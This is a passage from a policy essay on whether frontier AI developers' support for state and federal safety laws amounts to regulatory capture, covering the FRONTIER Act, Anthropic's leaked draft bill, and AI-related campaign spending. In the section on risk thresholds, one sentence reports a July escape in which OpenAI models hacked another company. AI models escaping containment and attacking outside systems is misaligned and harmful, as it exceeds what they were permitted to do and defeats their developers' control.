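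Khan also warns that Congress could override the state laws before the federal replacement is working. The FRONTIER Act has this flaw. It doesn't delay the override of state law, but it gives developers a year from enactment to publish a framework and undergo an audit. The licensed evaluations would start even later, up to a year after the Commerce Department licensed an evaluator that could take clients. California's framework duty is already in force, so for up to a year the bill could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. The bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and a state might argue that the word "new" spares existing laws. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reads the bill as overriding all three state laws.

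Another risk is that the opening offer becomes the final one. Mowshowitz, a blogger who mostly welcomed the blueprint, feared that Congress would weaken state laws that were already compromises, and that supporters would then spend their effort defending the weakened version. If Congress never returned to the subject, OpenAI's promise that the state laws were only a foundation would mean little. OpenAI can show that it is sincere by opposing any federal bill that overrides state laws without including the new evaluations.

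### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In June, Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Khan compares that framework to aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

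Critics thought the October draft fell well short of this. For example, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act is open to a milder version of this criticism, since the firms that carry out its yearly compliance audit must be experienced and independent but don't need a licence.

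Blocking a model would also be difficult. The Commerce Department would have to make its own case to a federal court, separately from any evaluator's findings. According to Hashim, the court would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a model, because it stops state courts and legislatures from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk.

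The draft would also leave only Congress able to strengthen the law. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, and states could not fill the gap. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal regime that can change over time. In these respects the draft is close to what the economics predicts from a company that wants to stay where it is.

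Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the criticism a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the statement. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language, which left out some of what Anthropic eventually wanted. The risk thresholds came directly from California law, though Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. Cimino also argued that the power to block a model was substantial and needed a guard against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody could ever use it.

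The point about thresholds is partly fair. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for casualties and damage, so critics who prefer that bill can't object to them only in Anthropic's. But California uses the figures to decide what a company must assess and report, while both federal texts use them to decide when the government may stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for reporting may be too high for an emergency. A repeat of July's escape at OpenAI, in which models hacked another company, might not meet it.

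Anthropic also had reason to worry about abuse. According to LawAI, the Commerce Department's export controls on the company's Fable model in practice forced it to withdraw the model from the public. The FRONTIER Act would give the same department's secretary, a political appointee, wide discretion. The secretary could issue a provisional order without the agreement of the department's AI security chief, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order until a final one replaced it. A harmless model might be off the market for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. But the bill would also make this procedure the only one the government may use to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, which might have prevented a repeat of the Fable episode.

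Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse the power to stop a model, but would still let them use it first and argue about it in court soon afterwards, since some AI accidents might be irreversible. When Cimino compared the draft to the rules on urgent workplace dangers, Mowshowitz answered that even under those rules a court can issue a temporary order without notice. Quick court review after a provisional order would meet most of Anthropic's concern without delaying the order. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer an expedited hearing, with a decision within 30 days of its application, but the Commerce Secretary makes that decision, not a judge.

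Cimino promised to revise the preemption language. The company called it "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino wanted to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. If the revision does this, states could do some of the updating that the draft does not let the Commerce Department do.

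A wish to raise rivals' costs is a poor explanation for the draft. Self-certified evaluators would make compliance cheap for Meta and xAI, which have lagged Anthropic on safety. A company that wanted to burden them would have asked for strict licensing. The court hearing would protect every developer equally. Hashim's explanation, that Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile administration, fits the text better. Hashim also credits the draft with stronger provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, so the draft did not simply copy the rules Anthropic already met.

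### What Amodei asked for in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Dario Amodei published in November 2026, is the best evidence that a leading developer might support much stronger rules. Amodei outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

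No current law requires a waiting period or resident evaluators. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period either, though its emergency orders could suspend a model's development as well as its release. Anthropic uses its own models heavily in its research, so the wait would be a large recurring burden on the company. In the formula above, both k and s would be high. A company that cared only about keeping rules it already met would have no reason to propose this.

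So far, though, Amodei has only published an essay. Cimino said in October that the ideas in Amodei's earlier essay on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to put them into policy language. The November outline also followed weeks of criticism from people whose good opinion matters to the company, and publishing it required little sacrifice. Stronger evidence would be a revised Anthropic bill that included the waiting period, or Anthropic lobbying for a bill that did.

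### Would those duties fall harder on rivals?

The effect on rivals differs by duty. Risk assessments and outside tests would cost Anthropic least, because it already does many of them. Resident evaluators would cost every laboratory roughly the same in office space, security and staff time, so they would take a larger share of smaller budgets. But as with the state laws, these sums are too small to drive a well-funded competitor out of the market.

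A government power to block training could hurt the leading developers, because they train the most capable models and so probably the most dangerous ones. It could also hurt laboratories with weak safeguards, which would give the government more reason to step in. Anthropic could gain from the power if its safeguards satisfied officials and a rival's did not, but its experience with Fable suggests that it can't count on this.

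The waiting period could matter most, and its effect would depend on how Congress defined "much stronger". If it meant much stronger than the best model from any developer, only the leader would have to wait, and everyone else could catch up. If it meant much stronger than the developer's own previous model, a company catching up in large steps would have to wait more often than a leader advancing in small ones, which would favour the leaders. It would be worth watching which definition Anthropic asks for.

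A mandatory wait would hurt a leader most against competitors that the law doesn't cover, since competitors that all waited equally often wouldn't lose ground to each other. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a foreign developer and has to wait 90 days before using each new generation of its models. If all its progress depended on the newest model's help, it would lose about three months of its lead per generation, and the lead would be gone after two. But its staff could keep working with the older model, so the loss would be smaller. If Anthropic lost only a third of its progress during each wait, the lead would last six generations.

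On balance, the November proposals look more like a sacrifice than a way to burden rivals, though not a purely selfless one, because a waiting period that bound every American laboratory would spare Anthropic from having to slow down alone. In December, Axios reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. They probably would not have done so if they had expected it to favour Anthropic.

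### What an incumbent's defence would protect

A company that lobbies to keep a federal safety law helps preserve a minimum standard. If the law also bars states from setting stricter rules, the same lobbying protects the company from those rules.

A ceiling therefore gives a law more defenders. In the retention condition, G + D > r, D is the value of whatever else depends on the rule. Under a ceiling, D includes everything the company saves by not having to follow stricter or conflicting state laws. A developer that gained nothing from its rivals' costs could still fight repeal, because repeal would let states regulate again. But the law it defends may be weak, and it would also accept any substitute that kept the ceiling and dropped the duties.

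A federal law that only sets a minimum standard may not have enough votes to pass. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. If a federal law can pass only by preempting state rules, the scope of that preemption matters a great deal. Mowshowitz would accept a bar on state rules that duplicate federal ones about frameworks, audits and transparency, but not a bar on all state rules about frontier risk. The FRONTIER Act is close to the narrower version. Its list of preempted subjects covers disclosure, outside verification and incident reporting, so a state could arguably still require a working shutdown mechanism.

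Congress could also let the preemption expire. The June discussion draft limited it to three years, Roll Call reported, but the FRONTIER Act has no end date. With an expiry date, developers that wanted to keep the preemption would have to ask Congress to renew it, and legislators could demand stricter duties in return. The duties should not expire on the same date. If they lapsed while the preemption continued, companies could get the effect of repeal by waiting.

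When a law delegates power to an agency, the standard can rise without another vote. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and to revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology makes the evaluator's methods obsolete. But the department may only raise, not lower, the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the department could not bring those models under the law.

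An agency that can tighten a rule can usually loosen it too. A company could defend the statute in Congress while pressing the agency for milder requirements, much as oil companies did with methane. Khan expects the most technically capable companies to have constant influence over a body that revises its own standards, especially if that body develops its tests with them. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. The FRONTIER Act already requires public notice and comment before the department changes a rule.

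Congress could go further and forbid the agency to set requirements weaker than those of the strictest state law in force when the federal law passes. The agency could still make the requirements stricter. A company that defended such a law against repeal would also be defending that power, whether or not it wanted to.

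## Is their support regulatory capture?

The evidence so far doesn't show that frontier developers have captured safety rules to shut out competitors. The evidence is stronger for a milder charge, that the industry got legislators to drop the most demanding parts of the rules. But in New York, where that charge is most plausible, most of the known lobbying came from companies that opposed the law.

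### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that an industry has captured a regulation if it deliberately and repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that evidence could prove them wrong
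- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

A company's profit from a rule is not enough to show regulatory capture, because nearly every rule benefits somebody. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi made an argument very similar to the conjecture about AI developers. He wrote that large textile companies had stopped seeking changes to the cotton dust standard once they complied with it, presumably because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because the public likes it, because of inertia, or because American institutions make any change difficult.

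In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act regulating railroads. Olney expected the new Interstate Commerce Commission to come to share the railroads' view and to protect them from harsher laws. His letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. A similar memo from an AI developer would reveal a good deal about why the company defended a rule, but it wouldn't show that the rule had stopped serving the public.

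This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the board that used to control entry to the American airline industry comes closest to meeting it, but they consider the proof elusive even there. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard to identify. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed. That works for an agency that strays from its instructions, but not when companies are suspected of shaping the statute itself.

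### Why a captured rule can still be worth keeping

Capture is strong if the public would be better off without the rule, or with a completely new one. It is weak if the industry has made the rule less useful but the public still gains from it. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this as simple arithmetic. With the cutoff set at zero:

net benefit = benefits − costs − loss from industry influence

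Suppose a reporting law would prevent $500 million of expected harm and cost $100 million a year. Lobbyists get its audit requirement removed, which lowers the benefit by $300 million. The public still gains $100 million a year, so the capture is weak and repeal would be a mistake. If the lobbying had lowered the benefit by $450 million, the law would do $50 million of net harm a year and the capture would be strong.

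By this definition, capture depends on how much good the rule does, so a law drafted entirely to suit companies could still be only weakly captured. A company can also profit from a rule without capturing it. If the reporting law moved $50 million of profit from one developer to another, the public would lose only to the extent that weaker competition raised prices or held back useful products.

Capture can work in two directions, and both feature in the argument about AI. Stigler worried about industries that obtain rules to keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken a rule or its enforcement, and they think it has become the more common problem. One of their examples is the George W. Bush administration's use of federal preemption to deregulate.

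### The charge that safety rules protect an oligopoly

Free-market critics think the leading developers want rules heavy enough to keep competitors out. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's parable, sincere campaigners whose cause also helps people with something to sell. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* draws an analogy to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic medicines never reach the market. It describes restrictions on open-source models as part of Anthropic's plan. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

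One reply is that the rules exempt small companies. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should put fewer hurdles in front of young companies that aren't working at the frontier. An exemption answers the complaint about start-ups, but incumbents have more to fear from a well-funded company that is about to join them, which would soon lose its exemption. A better reply is that complying with the rules is cheap. Even the deliberately high figure of $20 million a year is only about 1% of the estimated cost of one frontier model.

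The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing for open weights. None of the three state laws requires developers to be able to withdraw every copy of a model, but if Anthropic or OpenAI lobbied for that requirement, the comparison with generic medicines would be fair.

Defenders also say that the rules would burden the developers that support them. That defence is convincing only where the rules would burden the supporter at least as much as its rivals, as the waiting period Amodei proposed in November might burden Anthropic.

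Opposition from other large developers is only weak evidence against regulatory capture. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", which makes an industry-wide plot unlikely. But Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also covers influence by one part of an industry, and rivals would naturally object to a rule designed to hurt them.

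### The charge that weak rules keep out strong ones

Critics on the left mostly want regulation but don't want the companies to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but argues that Amodei shouldn't set the pace of the race because he runs the company that is winning it.

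*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big tech to regulate itself, in an essay of 30 November. So the dispute is more about whose draft Congress should start from than about whether it should act.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) explain how safety work can hold off regulation. They adapt a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguished technologies that help a company avoid a law from efforts to change the law. Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety evaluations to change the law. A company that develops the tests becomes the authority on what anyone can test, and it can offer voluntary commitments in place of legal duties. They cite Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, which called the immaturity of AI evaluation "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively,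 too early".

Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless, and Amodei may have been right in 2024 that the science of testing was immature. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that his plan included mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. This complicates Yew and Judge's account, because Anthropic would have had little reason to drop the immaturity argument two years later if it had been merely an excuse.

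*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how companies influence American AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with policy experts in government, research and civil society, including a few in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none at all.

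| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which risks, measures and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money, computing power and jobs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise favourable examples |
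| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to executives and technical insiders |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles, host events with news outlets and build ties with journalists |

Agenda-setting is the channel most relevant to the state laws. One interviewee thought that companies' voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's policy of tying safeguards to a model's capabilities, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it then required large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. Successful agenda-setting would produce this requirement, but a sensible legislator might also choose it when the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

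Most of the experts interviewed didn't think the industry had captured American AI policy. Only three talked about companies using policy to limit competition, and one of them said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought developers had no reason to seek such barriers yet because they hadn't built successful businesses, though they since have.

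The study is limited evidence about 2026. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers showed interviewees a list of channels, which may have influenced their answers. No state had passed a frontier safety law at the time, so the experts could describe how companies influenced the debate but not whether those companies would defend a law.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of similar tactics in 100 news articles and sorted them using a list of 27 mechanisms. The most common involved shaping public debate and evading or disputing existing law. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. These are arguments for fewer rules, which is some evidence against the oligopoly charge. But the count depends on what journalists chose to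 cover, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

### What would tell the two charges apart

The two charges imply opposite faults in the rules. Developers who want to protect an oligopoly would favor rules heavier than the risks justify, while developers who want to head off serious regulation would favor rules that are too light.

| What to look at | Rules that are too heavy | Rules that are too light | Record so far |
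|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' own practices | Change somewhat, but less than rivals' | Hardly change | The state laws mostly match earlier voluntary practice |
| Exemptions for small companies | Leaders try to narrow them | Leaders accept them | OpenAI and Anthropic support sparing small developers |
| Independent evaluation | Leaders welcome it if rivals would struggle | Leaders resist it | Anthropic backed the Massachusetts evaluations; OpenAI objected and Google reportedly did too |
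| Federal preemption | Leaders want a demanding national law | Leaders want a ceiling near the present level | OpenAI and Anthropic want some stronger duties, but also limits on state law |

So far the record fits the second charge better, mainly because the enacted laws require so little change from the leading developers. One popular defence of the companies is that independent experts want safety rules too, so the rules are unlikely to be just a scheme to exclude competitors. This answers only the first charge, because the experts who criticised Anthropic's October draft wanted it to be stricter, which is the same complaint the left makes.

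A safety rule could require too little of leading developers and still burden their rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up.

A badly designed rule could even make AI less safe. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models one company that builds general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets minimum safety requirements badly, the first company can cut its own safety work and rely on what the law requires of the second. The state laws avoid this problem because they bind the companies that train the models. But several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies had pressed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of on general-purpose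 models. Such rules would be closer to the arrangement that backfires in the paper.

### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

Competitors that agree to develop their products more slowly limit what customers can buy and save the money they would have spent racing each other. The saving could be far larger than anything a leading developer would gain from reporting rules. If a joint slowdown let Anthropic postpone a tenth of its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments by a year, and its cost of capital is 10% a year, it would save about $8 billion. But it would also have to wait for revenue from better models, so the net gain is uncertain.

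In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, an idea Anthropic had raised. A good motive might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would endanger the public. Developers that agreed among themselves to slow down might well need an exemption from Congress.

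But Amodei has mostly asked for government action. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei was among more than 1,200 laboratory employees who signed a July statement asking the government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Karpf says the September essay called for a slowdown and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. The November outline would have Congress impose the waiting period. A developer that waits because a statute requires it has not joined a conspiracy, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for a law that limits competition. A waiting period imposed by Congress therefore shouldn't need an antitrust exemption.

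The cartel objection would apply to any private agreement the companies made before Congress acted. Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but public approval isn't an agreement to delay anything. If the companies did seek an exemption, its terms would show a lot about their purpose. Companies that wanted safety could let a public official decide when the slowdown began and ended, and apply it to every developer above a stated level of capability. They could also accept an exemption that expired after a fixed time and forbade any discussion of prices or customers, whereas a cartel would want to set the terms itself.

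### Applying the standard to a law and a plan

New York's RAISE Act is a good test of the charge that companies keep rules weak. One reasonable view is that the public is better served when a large developer isn't the only judge of whether it keeps its safety commitments. Evidence that no competent auditors existed, for instance, could refute this view. The first version of the bill required outside testing and the enacted version doesn't, so on this view the law moved away from the public interest.

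The industry may have caused the change, since large developers' trade associations lobbied against the bill before the requirement was removed. But New York may also have wanted to match California's law, which had no such requirement either. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would need drafts, letters or testimony connecting the lobbying to that particular deletion.

If the industry did cause it, the capture was probably weak. Suppose five large developers each spent the full $20 million a year because of the New York law alone. The $100 million total would be worth paying if the law reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, so people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about the law. But the law's true cost is almost certainly below $100 million a year, and repealing it wouldn't bring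 back the missing requirement.

Amodei's November plan is a test of the oligopoly charge, since it is the plan Sacks was attacking. Amodei published the plan, so the attempt to influence policy is obvious. But Congress hasn't adopted it, so critics can allege only attempted capture. They would still need to explain why the plan would harm the public more than it helped. They could argue that every delay postpones medical and scientific uses of the models, but that is a different argument from saying that Anthropic would profit.

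Evidence of intent could still emerge. It would count against Anthropic if it pressed for a waiting period that mostly delayed companies that were trying to catch up, or for restrictions on open weights that its own tests didn't support. Internal documents might also show that executives valued the plan for its effect on competitors, much as Philip Morris's files showed why it wanted a regulator.

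### Safeguards against capture

People who regard capture as inevitable often recommend deregulation. Moss and Carpenter accept that remedy for some cases of strong capture, but repealing a rule that companies have weakened would only finish what the companies started. Moss and Carpenter recommend making agencies harder to influence.

To guard against capture, Wei and colleagues want government and civil society to have their own technical staff and independent funding, so they don't have to rely on developers to explain the technology. New York's new AI office is still far from that. Moss and Carpenter note that dividing power among several regulators can make collusion harder. But in a complicated field, it can also spread scarce expertise more thinly and leave every agency more dependent on the industry. States would run into this problem if each built its own AI office.

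Auditors need protection as well. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that AI auditors go to the same events as the companies they may have to assess. Illinois has rules to keep auditors independent, but the developer still hires the auditor. A public body could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all large developers, so that they would have less reason to worry about losing a client.

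Disclosure should start before a bill exists. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies may have the most influence then, because that stage determines how legislators frame the problem. Congressional offices could publish any draft legislation that a company gives them. The public saw Anthropic's October draft only because someone leaked it. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, and many thought little could be done about policymakers' deference to high-status executives.

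Some safeguards target agencies that do too little. Public comment periods and court challenges let outsiders object to weak decisions. Some agencies could appoint internal "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, propose having the White House office that reviews new regulations also examine cases where an agency has failed to act. In New York, reviewers could similarly ask why the AI office had not used its power to consider further reporting requirements.

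None of these measures has a track record in AI regulation yet. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that the field has enormous potential for capture and that existing proposals for preventing it are inadequate. The first test may come in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin and the state can start to see whether auditors who find serious problems get hired again.

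## How much would their support help the rules last?

Support from frontier developers would probably make the testing and reporting rules somewhat harder to repeal, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to keep them in place. There are only a few of these companies, they have little money at stake in the rules, and most of what they have built to comply would keep its value if the rules were repealed. They might also be content with a rule that remained law but did very little.

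### How a law creates its own defenders

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviewed research on policy feedback, the effect of a law on later politics. A law can give people money or authority, which they then organise to keep. American Civil War veterans, for instance, became an organised lobby after Congress began making their pensions more generous.

A law can also become hard to repeal because people have arranged their lives around it. Under Social Security, American workers pay the pensions of people who have already retired. Moving to private accounts would have forced one generation to pay for its parents' retirement as well as its own, so President Reagan could not privatise the system. Britain had no mature equivalent, and Margaret Thatcher could move much of its pension provision to the private sector.

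*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines why some reforms last while others erode. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, is the model of a durable reform. According to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms*, it eliminated the agency that had defended the old system and bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from regulation. New airlines appeared, and carriers invested in routes that suited an open market. Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that policies tend to last longer when they lead businesses to make investments that are hard to reverse.

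That sounds like the conjecture about AI developers, but the airlines' new routes made money because of deregulation and would have lost value if Congress had reversed it. A reporting system that an AI developer builds to comply with the law doesn't bring in any money. If the law is repealed, the developer loses at most its head start on rivals.

### Why many laws fail to find defenders

In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), Patashnik and Zelizer argue that laws often fail to build support for themselves. The benefits may be too small or arrive too slowly. Opponents may keep their organisations and money. The law may have passed by only a narrow majority, which encourages the losing side to keep fighting and makes businesses doubt that the government will stick to it.

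The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crash, had all of these problems. Its main benefit, a lower chance of another crash, was too distant for voters to rely on. Congress passed it largely along party lines and left the details to regulators, so the banks' lobbyists turned to them. In the first quarter of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the Act. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed.

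Patashnik and Zelizer didn't think the huge sums banks had already spent on compliance would be enough to make them defend the law. They asked whether banks had also reorganised in ways that would be costly to undo, and found only partial signs that they had. The industry seemed to prefer a diluted law, with enough oversight to "give the banks cover", over either the full law or its repeal.

A law can also mobilise its opponents. Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, traces such backlashes to policies that impose losses, overreach or challenge arrangements that people value. SoRelle (2025), reviewing the book, explains that opponents need a motive, the means to organise and an opportunity to be heard, and that the American system offers many such opportunities. SoRelle objects that the book's definition of backlash is too broad, since an interest group that fights to keep its money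 may just be engaging in ordinary politics. This distinction matters little for how long AI rules last, because an ordinary lobby can get a law repealed as effectively as an angry movement can.

Laws are most likely to be changed or repealed when they are young. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that, in each of its first ten years, a government programme has a 4% to 5% chance of being changed or terminated, including a 1% chance of being terminated. Over the decade, it has roughly a one in ten chance of being terminated and more than a one in three chance of being changed or terminated. The research covers federal spending programmes, so it is only a rough guide to state safety laws such as California's SB 53, which has been in force for eleven months.

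### Do AI rules meet the conditions?

Developers would keep doing most of their safety work without the rules. Complying therefore adds little to their costs, but they would also lose very little if the rules were repealed.

Developers would have more reason to defend the law if some of their sales depended on it. If banks or government departments bought a model because it had passed a legally required audit, repeal would put that revenue at risk, much as re-regulation would have threatened the airlines' routes. Legislators who want the Illinois audit to last could therefore make it useful to the companies that undergo it, for example by having government buyers accept it as proof of safety.

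Developers also spend little on complying with the laws. Anthropic has given an advocacy group for AI safeguards as much as it might spend on compliance in two years, even at a deliberately high estimate of $20 million a year, so it can hardly have donated the money to protect its compliance spending. The power companies that defended the mercury standards, by contrast, had spent billions on compliance.

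The stakes could grow, though. Pierson borrows four conditions from research on why industries get stuck with one technology: high set-up costs, learning through practice, benefits from doing what others do, and a belief that the arrangement will win out. Set-up costs for AI rules are low by the industry's standards. But auditors and developers should get faster with practice, and a procedure built for California mostly works in New York and Illinois too. Each additional state that copies these laws makes a common system more useful.

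The threat of a congressional override can weaken developers' support for the state laws before any vote. A developer that expects an override has good reason to put off preparing for the Illinois audits. If enough companies wait, few will have anything to lose when Congress considers one.

Repeal would save hardly any company much money, yet opponents have raised about $100 million. They are probably less worried about the reports required today than about what legislatures will require next, so keeping the present rules light won't win them over. Unlike airline deregulation, the AI laws have done nothing to weaken their opponents.

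Other defenders are still scarce. Illinois will create work for auditors, but not until 2028. The fees that large developers pay towards New York's AI office partly protect it from budget cuts. Dodd-Frank similarly funded a new consumer bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of through Congress. But the New York office is still too small to be much of an advocate for the law.

The public is worried about AI but not attached to these particular rules. In a September CNN poll, more than 75% of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). In November, voters voted against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. But a voter who is angry about an electricity bill may never have heard of a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Patashnik also thinks organised groups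 usually matter more to a law's survival than opinion polls do.

### The money for and against regulation in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses a different tracker and counts $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favour stronger rules and $27.9 million from groups that favour lighter ones.

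| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million to the super PAC |
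| Funds | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025; just over $20 million left | Over $80 million raised by the nonprofit by 30 June 2026 |
| New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |

Leading the Future began before California enacted SB 53, so it was reacting to bills as well as laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces this method to the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions on the 2024 elections to reward allies and punish critics.

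The contest over Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was the clearest use of that method. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about two fifths of it on that race. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The opponents of regulation therefore beat the law's sponsor without electing anyone who disagreed with it. But a state legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill now knows that it might attract $8 million in attacks. Patashnik (2022) warns in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* that the threat of backlash can be enough to make policymakers timid.

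Leading the Future did badly in the autumn. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed also lost. Tomorrow Together, a separate committee that supports limits on AI and data centres, won all six races it entered.

It is hard to say how much AI affected these results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that larger shares named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

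The new Congress should be less likely to override the state laws without replacing them. That protection comes from voters, and later elections could remove it. The issue is also starting to divide the parties. By late October, according to Rouhandeh, groups that favour the industry had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Sceptics had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Patashnik says that laws passed by one party alone are more likely to face repeal later. A federal safety law that only Democrats supported would therefore be at greater risk than one with Republican votes, whether or not Anthropic or OpenAI supported it.

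### What Anthropic's money paid for

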